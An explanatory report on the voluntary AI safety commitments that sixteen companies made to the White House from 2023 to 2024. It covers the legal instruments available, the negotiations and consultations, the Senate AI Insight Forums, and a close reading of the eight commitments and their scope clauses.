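# Voluntary AI Commitments in Place of Binding Federal Regulation in the United States, 2023 to 2025

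## What the United States had in place of an AI law in early 2023

Between July and September 2023, fifteen technology companies made eight promises to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The promises, known as the 2023 commitments, were voluntary, and the text set no penalty for breaking them. Congress passed no general AI law then or in the following two years. The commitments had to serve some of the purposes that a law might have served, and people still disagree over whether they helped prepare for a law or made it easier to delay one.

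The commitments deal mainly with frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or beyond the most capable level of their time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the text, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, gives OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples from mid-2023. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or fail. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Watermarking means building a detectable signal into an AI-generated image or recording so that people can tell where it came from.

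### The instruments a government can use

The federal government can influence companies through five kinds of instrument, which differ in who makes them, whom they bind, what happens after a breach and who can undo them.

A statute is the strongest instrument. Both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. It can bind anyone, and Congress sets the consequences of a breach, such as fines or lawsuits by the people harmed. Only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. A president cannot "single-handedly repeal or amend" a statute, according to a 2016 note by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*.

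Statutes often leave the details to a federal agency. A rule written under that authority binds companies and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Breaking the rule brings whatever penalties the parent statute provides. Rulemaking is slow because it takes several steps. The agency publishes a proposal, cites its legal authority, and accepts comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. It then reviews the comments, responds to them when it publishes the final rule, and generally waits another 30 days before the rule takes effect. A White House office also reviews the more significant rules before publication. An agency must follow the same steps to repeal a rule. A court can throw out a rule that is arbitrary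 or exceeds the agency's authority, and Congress can overturn one by a fast-track resolution.

An executive order is a president's written instruction, in practice addressed mostly to federal officials. According to Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, its legal force comes from either the president's constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated. An order without either basis cannot create duties for a private company. An official who ignores a valid order may lose their job, while companies are affected mainly by what agencies do in response to the order. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, and Congress can nullify one that rests on power it delegated.

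In guidance, an agency explains how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. Agencies can issue and withdraw guidance quickly, without a comment period, and it is generally not binding. Ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but a company that does so may be breaking the statute that the guidance interprets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), critics complain that agencies treat their own guidance as binding and that companies feel pressure to follow it regardless, and courts have sometimes found that supposedly non-binding guidance was binding in effect.

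A voluntary commitment is a promise made by a company. Officials may ask for it and even help draft it, but it covers only the companies that sign. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment. It might also, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out, face a case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which can treat a broken public promise as deception. The company can also withdraw without following any procedure or getting permission.

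### Federal guidance and general law by the spring of 2023

The federal government had by then produced two general documents on the risks of AI. Neither was enforceable.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under its five principles, people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination by algorithms and abusive uses of their data. They should know when an automated system is making a decision about them, and why. They should also be able to opt out and reach a person where appropriate. The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and the document's examples include hiring, credit and patient care.

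Some of the blueprint's recommendations were demanding. Under the first principle, developers should test a system before deployment, submit it to independent evaluation, publish the results whenever possible and be prepared not to deploy it at all. But the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attached a legal disclaimer stating that the blueprint was "non-binding" and did not "constitute U.S. government policy". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) suggested that the administration may have chosen this modest form because it recognised how hard it would be to get legislation through the next Congress. The firm still expected federal agencies to follow the blueprint's lead.

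The second document had a firmer legal basis. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, to write it. NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) on 26 January 2023, after what it described as 18 months of close collaboration with the private and public sectors. The framework is a manual for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and it divides their work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the whole organisation. "Map" means working out the context in which a system operates and what could go wrong there, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them. Although Congress had required NIST to write the framework, its use was voluntary, and organisations could adopt all,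 some or none of it.

Existing laws already applied to AI companies. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," said Lina Khan, the chair of the FTC. On 25 April 2023 the heads of the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues), which gave examples. A lender cannot excuse a breach of consumer finance law by saying that its credit model is too complex to explain. The Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants, and the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to software that helps choose whom to hire. The FTC had already made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

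The FTC used its existing powers in July 2023 to open an investigation into OpenAI. Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, two academics who expected little from the voluntary commitments, told Tech Brew (2023) that the agency was an effective regulator in the absence of a federal AI law. But the older statutes did not specifically require the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities before release, or to tell the government the results. The closest thing to such a requirement was a warning in the joint statement that a company might violate the FTC Act if it deployed AI before taking steps to assess and reduce the risks. According to its closing note, the statement was "not enforceable" and created no new obligations. Lawyers at WilmerHale (2023) read it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely in the near term.

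### The calls for action

Three public interventions in ten weeks made that position harder to hold. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for developers and outside experts to write shared safety protocols in the meantime, which independent experts would audit. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

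Besides the pause, which press coverage focused on, the letter called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. Most of these measures would have required an act of Congress.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Altman said that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Licensing is among the most binding forms of regulation, because a company that needs a licence may not operate without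 one.

The senators were receptive. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened the hearing with a warning about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, 2023). The law firm Pillsbury listed Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among supporters of the idea of a federal AI agency. But support from a handful of senators at one hearing did not amount to a majority in both chambers, and Altman's enthusiasm did not last. Fortune (2025) contrasted the 2023 testimony with Altman's return to the Senate two years later, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

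On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

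The statement was short and proposed no agency, licence or pause, so people who disagreed about those measures could all sign it, but it also contained nothing for legislators to enact. Not every expert accepted its premise. Bender, a linguist whose work was cited in the pause letter's first footnote, described to Tech Brew a "weird fantasy world" in which AI becomes sentient or autonomous and takes over, and suggested that some companies were playing up to it more than others.

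### Why the White House turned to the companies

President Biden could not answer any of this with a statute. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023 and Democrats controlled the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties to pass. Agency rules also depended on Congress, because an agency can regulate only where a statute gives it the power. The administration evidently thought it did not have enough of that power. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, as saying that the administration would press Congress for experts, capacity and "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". Biden could issue an executive order without Congress, and he signed one on AI in October 2023, but even an order takes time. Richards describes drafts circulating among agencies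 for comment, commonly through three rounds, before Justice Department lawyers review the result.

Voluntary commitments needed only the companies' consent. The White House began meeting with company leaders in May and was able to announce the first seven signatories on 21 July, a little over nine weeks after Altman's testimony. Officials said they chose this approach for its speed. "We cannot afford to wait a year or two," Zients said of the regulatory process, in a remark quoted by Pillsbury. PBS reported at the time that the White House intended the commitments as an immediate way to address risks, ahead of a longer effort to pass laws in Congress.

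Officials could be expected to describe their own choice in those terms. Bender's explanation was less flattering. She supposed that the White House felt "stymied by the split Congress" and wanted "to look like they're doing something", as Tech Brew reported. Both explanations could be true, since an administration that lacks the votes for a law can believe the matter is urgent and also want something to announce. No public statement from that July shows how much each motive counted.

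The administration and its critics agreed at least that a law was needed. Zients and other officials told reporters that it would be difficult to keep up with the technology unless Congress passed stricter rules and paid for regulators to enforce them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wrote in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that "we both agree that voluntary commitments are not enough" and called on Congress and federal regulators to put enforceable rules in place.

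## How the commitments were negotiated, and who took part

The White House chief of staff's office ran the negotiation. Zients oversaw it, and his deputy, Bruce Reed, developed the strategy. Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023) that senior officials met two or three times a week that spring to work on AI. Reed had once advised Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. He said in *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from autumn 2023, that this work had persuaded him that advocates and government could compel the industry to write new rules for itself. He had also watched Congress fail to pass a general privacy law in 2022.

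### Four chief executives on 4 May

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials, including the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the White House counsel, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. President Biden dropped in and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what protections society most needed, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) said that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she and Biden were prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation.

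According to the White House (2023), the discussion covered how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate whether those systems were safe and effective, and how to secure them against attack. Eleven weeks later, the White House arranged the finished commitments under the closely matching headings of trust, safety and security. The published outcome of the meeting was an agreement that more work was needed and a promise from the executives to keep talking to the administration.

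According to the profile of Reed, officials also told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. The government was asking the companies it might regulate to make the first proposals. The White House left this request out of its public summary.

That first contact also led to a public evaluation of AI systems at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the model-sharing company Hugging Face were among the firms that agreed to it, CFO Dive reported. At the companies' request, the White House also held a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity threats, which it mentioned in its July fact sheet. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet. One of the eight commitments is to protect model weights from theft, but the White House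 did not say whether the idea came from that meeting.

### Workers, critics and rights groups

The administration held at least four sessions with people from outside the AI companies between late May and mid-July. On 23 May officials heard from workers whose employers monitor them with automated systems. The workers came from call centres, warehouses, health care, gig work and trucking, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Examines Worker Surveillance, AI Ahead of Rules Push* (2023). Staff from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Labor Relations Board also attended, according to the 4As, an advertising trade association. The session followed a public request for information about workplace surveillance, which was separate from the work on the commitments.

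Biden met eight experts behind closed doors in San Francisco on 20 June, to get what Diamond called a non-industry perspective. The press pool report, archived by The American Presidency Project (2023), names them:

- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League
- Rob Reich and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University
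- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna
- Sal Khan of the online teaching site Khan Academy

Several of them were well-known critics of the industry, and two had ties to Reed, who had worked for Steyer and helped set up Tristan Harris's organisation. Steyer said afterwards that a "small handful of large companies" could not be left to drive the future of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). Li said the group's message was to invest in the public sector. The White House announced no decision from the meeting. The day before, Biden had attended two fundraisers in Silicon Valley, one of them co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board. The Los Angeles Times described the president as engaging both sides while his campaign looked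 for wealthy donors.

On 30 June eleven union representatives met officials from the National Economic Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the vice president's office. They came from unions of teachers, screenwriters, actors, stagehands, communications workers, public employees, lorry drivers, car workers and food workers, and from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The White House (2023) recorded complaints about software that tracks the pace of work, often inaccurately, and about employers using AI to cut jobs or make schedules less predictable. Performers and writers feared losing control of their voices, likenesses and work. The unions asked that workers help decide how employers use AI.

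Vice President Harris hosted the last session, on 12 July. Her ten guests included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Jo Ann Jenkins of AARP, which represents older Americans, and Sneha Revanur of the youth group Encode Justice. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), they described scams aimed at the elderly, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because a tracker was timing them. As in earlier sessions, the participants agreed that more work was needed.

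Participants told theGrio that the discussion was substantive (*VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023). Several of them raised police use of AI, and Givens told CyberScoop that the White House gave no immediate response (*Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI*).

### The drafting and the first seven signatures

The drafting was under way before most of these groups were heard. On 9 June Zients said on a podcast that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The San Francisco meeting was eleven days later, the union session three weeks later and the vice president's session more than a month later. On 20 June a senior official told Diamond that the companies would announce commitments "crafted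 in coordination with the White House" within about a month, and that the government would use unspecified "appropriate methods" to make sure they kept them.

The fullest account of how the commitments were written is two sentences in the profile of Reed. His office, "working with the companies", put together a document setting out what the firms might agree to, and the White House announced the result in July. When critics called it toothless, officials replied that it was what had been possible in a month. The White House released no drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which side proposed a given promise, what the companies refused, or how Amazon, Inflection and Meta came to join the four firms from the May meeting. But because the document started from what the companies might accept, it was unlikely to contain anything that would seriously inconvenience them, whichever side drafted it.

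The White House consulted other governments about the commitments before announcing them. Its fact sheet named 20, including those of Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Brazil. Common Dreams reported that Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noticed that the list omitted the European Union, which was then negotiating a binding AI law. In the same fact sheet, the White House mentioned the July session with labour and rights groups, but described it as a discussion of AI's risks and did not say that officials had consulted those groups on the text.

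The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their representatives joined Biden at the White House on 21 July 2023. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists them as Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud business, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Kent Walker of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Nick Clegg of Meta, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

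An official told reporters that the commitments were meant to spread practices some firms already followed, such as OpenAI's red-teaming, to all of them, while also "pushing the envelope" (Roll Call, *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says*, 2023). Microsoft separately said it would support a national registry of high-risk AI systems. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported that it also said it would support a licensing regime for highly capable models. Neither idea was in the common text, so at least one signatory was willing to endorse stronger regulation than the group had agreed to. Some smaller competitors, however, suspected that licensing would favor the large firms, which could best afford to comply.

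### What outside groups asked for and what the text contains

Some of the concerns raised in the spring and summer sessions appear in the commitments. The companies promised to prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and to discuss fairness in public reports on their models. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, which the White House presented as a protection against fraud. This partly addresses AARP's concern about scams, though a watermark helps only when the scammer uses a system that applies one.

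These passages are hard to attribute to the sessions, because bias and privacy were already central to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Reed had overseen, and voice cloning was one of his chief fears. He might well have asked the companies for the same things without the sessions.

The unions got much less. The companies agreed to support the education and training of students and workers, according to WilmerHale's summary of the text. The unions had also asked for a say in how employers use AI and for protection from surveillance and unsafe work rates, but the commitments address neither. The companies in the negotiations mostly built models, while the harms the unions described happen in the workplaces of those companies' customers.

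Wiley had asked for "meaningful regulation" and for companies to be accountable and transparent in preventing harm, according to Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023). The promises of testing and public reporting provide some transparency. O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the text called for outside scrutiny without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

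Givens's requests on 12 July are the best documented, because CDT (2023) published her remarks in full. She asked for three things:

- a comprehensive policy for the federal government's own purchase, use and funding of AI
- specific directives against discrimination in federally funded programmes, with more resources for law enforcement to tackle fraud
- more guidance and enforcement by agencies in their own sectors, perhaps with a task force and shared technical infrastructure for the enforcement agencies

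All of these were tasks for the government that no company's promise could have accomplished. She also warned that attention to generative AI and the long-term risks of highly capable models might distract from harms people were already suffering.

Givens had more success with the executive order that Biden signed in October. She said in the profile of Reed that she and CDT were "thrilled" with its attention to present-day problems, such as the use of AI to screen tenants. If the civil-society sessions had any effect, it is more likely to be found in the order than in the commitments, because officials could write instructions to agencies without the companies' agreement.

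Participants in the sessions generally welcomed the July announcement and asked for more. Reich called it "a big step forward for AI governance", while Givens called it "only a first step" and wanted enforceable requirements, according to Common Dreams. Steyer was more doubtful. He told O'Brien and Miller that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges.

### Nine more signatories

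On 12 September 2023 Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, met executives from eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This group was more varied than the first seven. Nvidia designs the chips that most large models run on, Scale AI prepares training data, and Adobe and Salesforce sell software to businesses. Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British, although the White House later referred to all fifteen companies as American.

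The eight companies that joined in September accepted the same eight promises, but the White House softened one line of its summary. In July it had written that AI's track record showed the "insidiousness and prevalence" of dangers such as bias. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it changed this to their "potential magnitude and prevalence". The September announcement also described the commitments as an "important bridge to government action", and promised an executive order and continued work on bipartisan legislation.

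Apple signed on 26 July 2024, a year after the first group. The White House announced this at the top of a progress report on the executive order, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The administration said that its agencies had met every deadline in the order so far. It described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", and the main text of the announcement did not mention a bill in Congress. The word "cornerstones" may imply that the commitments were meant to last rather than serve as a bridge, but the wording of a press release is weak evidence of that.

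### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Congress was holding its own consultation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, had welcomed the July commitments but told Roll Call that the task "requires legislation to build and expand on" them. To prepare for that legislation, he organised nine AI Insight Forums with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first took place on 13 September 2023, the day after the second signing round, and the last two on 6 December. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security.

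More than 150 people spoke at the nine forums. The first had 22 guests, including the chief executives of seven of the fifteen signatories: Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. Elon Musk and Bill Gates also attended. Several guests, including Shuler, Wiley, Tristan Harris and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, had already made their case to the White House. Schumer also included Shuler in a closed-door meeting in late October and held a private forum with labour leaders on 1 November, according to The Washington Times (2023).

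Schumer kept the press and the public out of the forums. At the first one, more than 60 senators listened while he moderated, and they could submit questions only in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying senators in private without having to answer their questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked why Congress would take advice from the largest technology companies on regulating them and then shut the public out. Outside groups complained that industry had too many seats.

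Schumer had explained his reasons in a speech that June. In an ordinary hearing each senator gets about five minutes, often on a different subject from the last, and he thought Congress would not learn enough that way before the technology moved on. He also expected people who disagreed to speak more frankly to one another in private. Senate committees went on holding public hearings, and Schumer's office published written statements from participants.

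Holding the forums in private had some merit, since senators did need to learn the subject and televised hearings reward performance. But closed meetings also let executives avoid being held to their answers. Altman's proposal for a licensing agency was on the public record because he had made it at an open hearing. Schumer reported that every guest at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. This was the forum's best-known result, but it did not commit anyone to a particular rule.

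The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, a level that a national commission had proposed earlier. The senators supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and asked committees to consider legislation on many other subjects, but they drafted no bill and did not take up the idea of a licensing agency.

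Technology trade associations welcomed the research money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and other organisations argued in a "shadow report" that months of meetings had produced a plan to subsidise AI companies and very little to restrain them. Schumer answered that committees could now pass bills one subject at a time, as agreement emerged, without waiting for a single law that covered everything.

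## What the eight commitments said and what they left out

By the time the Senate forums opened, fifteen companies had already made voluntary commitments. Seven accepted the list in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July, and eight accepted a revised list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in September. Each list came with a shorter fact sheet, and some promises sound stronger in the fact sheets than in the full text.

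The July fact sheet and the full text differ on testing, for example. In the fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces, the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release". In the full text, they commit to a testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with no requirement to finish the tests before release. Testing before release does appear in the July document, but in a preamble that the White House wrote in its own voice.

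In the same preamble, the White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The September document has no preamble and adds several qualifications. Red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and with a company's contracts. Testers need to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House also added a sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. These changes suited a more varied group of signatories but also gave each company more room to decide that a promise did not apply to it.

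### The promises, deadlines and evidence

None of the eight commitments has a calendar deadline or specifies what would count as keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore had to set their own criteria in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each based on an excerpt, and the last column of the table draws mainly on those tests.

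| Commitment | Action promised | Deadline | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test models in-house and with outside experts for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security | None; applies to each major public release in scope | Published accounts of both kinds of testing, covering every listed risk |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for safety standards; work towards sharing information on risks | None | Membership of a forum with restricted access; non-public information given to other companies and to government |
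| 3. Model-weight security | Restrict access to unreleased weights, store them securely and guard against insiders | None | A description of the storage, the access rules and the insider-threat programme |
| 4. Third-party reporting of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme | None | Published programme rules that cover the company's AI systems |
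| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Mark AI-generated sound and images; provide a tool that detects them | None; applies to systems launched after the company has developed its marking method | Marks on the output, a working detection tool and participation in standards work |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses | None; applies to each significant public release in scope | A report that includes safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial tests |
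| 7. Research on societal risks | Prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy; empower safety teams; protect children | None | Published research, a safety team with resources or authority, and specific child-protection measures |
| 8. Help with major social problems | Support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer; support education and training | None | Research support beyond ordinary commercial services; courses open to people without technical training |

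The commitments' wording was hard to apply even with these tests. Two members of the team independently scored 16 companies on all 30 tests and agreed on 363 of the 480 results, or about 76%. Wang and colleagues said ambiguity in the commitments was a core source of the disagreements.

### Safety: red-teaming and information sharing

Red-teaming is among the more detailed commitments. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk:

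- help with making or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- the effects of connecting a model to other tools, including the ability to control physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies also promised to draw on independent experts, but the text does not specify how many, who chooses them or how much testing is enough. Some of this vagueness reflected the state of the science. The companies described the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, likewise wrote that there was no straightforward way to find all of a system's dangerous capabilities. His comment appears in CNAS's annotated version of the July fact sheet, *Biden-Harris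 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The information-sharing commitment is weaker than its title suggests. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments, but they firmly committed only to establishing or joining a forum that develops safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" exchanges about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, so a company could join, share nothing about its own models and arguably still comply.

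Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the other three July signatories were not members. It also suggests that the White House's endorsement could ease researchers' concern that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, might discourage companies from working together on safety.

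### Security: model weights and reports of flaws

Under the third commitment, companies treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They limit access to people whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. That programme must be "consistent with" the protection a company gives its most valuable secrets. The standard therefore depends on the company's existing practice, so a company with weak security could protect its weights just as weakly. Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, warned that newer laboratories in particular might not fully recognise the threat of Chinese theft. His colleague Tim Fist wanted companies to be able to prove that they had met particular commitments, because a security measure can exist on paper and still be inadequate.

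The fourth commitment lets companies either create a bounty, contest or prize for people who report weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or include AI systems in a bounty programme they already run. Software companies have traditionally paid bounties for conventional security flaws, so a company that takes the second option might pay someone who breaks into its chatbot's user accounts but not someone who talks the chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". The White House said in the fact sheet that a reporting mechanism allows flaws to be "found and fixed quickly", but the full text contains no promise to fix them.

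### Trust: labels, reports, research and social problems

The fifth commitment covers watermarking and provenance, meaning a record attached to a file that shows where it came from. A mark must identify the service or model that made the content, but it need not identify the user. The companies also agreed to develop tools that let people check whether a particular image or recording came from their systems. Content that people can easily tell apart from reality is exempt, as are the default voices of AI assistants. The promise to mark content applies only to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". A company therefore controls when the obligation begins and can keep launching systems without a watermark until it has developed one.

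Public reporting is the easiest commitment for an outsider to check, since the report itself is the evidence. The report must cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit for release. Companies may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that it would not be "responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, but each company decides for itself when the exception applies.

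The seventh commitment is the vaguest. Its title refers to research on societal risks, but in the body the companies "commit generally" to empowering safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other aims. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a company could protect children by stopping its model from producing sexual abuse material or by monitoring how young children use a chatbot. The text does not indicate which of these the signatories meant. In the fact sheet the companies also commit to "rolling out AI that mitigates" bias and discrimination, but the full text contains no such promise about products.

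The eighth commitment does not restrict the companies. They agreed to support the development of frontier AI for purposes such as detecting cancer early, adapting to climate change and fighting cyber threats, and to help citizens understand the technology. A company could do all of this as part of its ordinary research and marketing. Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for simply selling services to organisations that work on such problems.

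### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause limits the commitments that "mention particular models", which are those on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting. The commitments on information sharing, societal research and social problems do not depend on a particular model, so they apply to every signatory at all times.

In July the clause covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4 and four other released models as examples of that frontier. In September it changed the comparison to the most advanced model produced by "the company making the commitment".

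The commitments on testing and reporting can cover a weaker model and not a stronger one. Suppose that GPT-4 is the most powerful model on the market. Company A, which signed in July, releases its most powerful model yet, which equals GPT-4. The July clause covers only models that exceed the frontier, so Company A has not promised to red-team the model or publish a report on it. Company B, which signed in September, releases a model that is better than its previous one but still far weaker than GPT-4. The September clause covers this model, so Company B has promised both.

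If the two companies exchanged clauses, Company A's model would be in scope because it beats the company's own previous best, and Company B's would be out of scope because it is behind GPT-4. The White House may have changed the clause because several of the September signatories were well behind the frontier or did not mainly build models, and under the July wording most of the commitments might never have applied to them. The September document does not indicate whether the July signatories also accepted the new wording.

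The September version is broader in most cases, but it has its own gap because it refers to the best model a company has "produced", released or not. A company with a very powerful model in private use could release a somewhat weaker one that is still more powerful than anything on the market. The July clause would cover that release, but on a literal reading the September clause would not.

Both clauses also leave "current" undefined. If it means current at signing, the July wording covers every later model that surpasses GPT-4. If it means current at release, the threshold rises whenever any company releases a better model, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never reaches it. "Overall" is also unclear, because the text gives no test for comparing a model that is better at biology with one that is better at programming.

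In a comment published by CNAS, Fist observed that the July wording seemed to leave out specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth. In another, Withers described how researchers had reversed the purpose of a generative drug-discovery tool so that it identified thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool can be dangerous without being powerful "overall". But Fist thought it would be almost impossible to get voluntary promises for specialised systems, because so many more organisations can build them.

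### How long the promises last

In both versions, the companies say they intend to keep their promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect, with no fixed end date. This fits the administration's description of the commitments as a bridge to government action.

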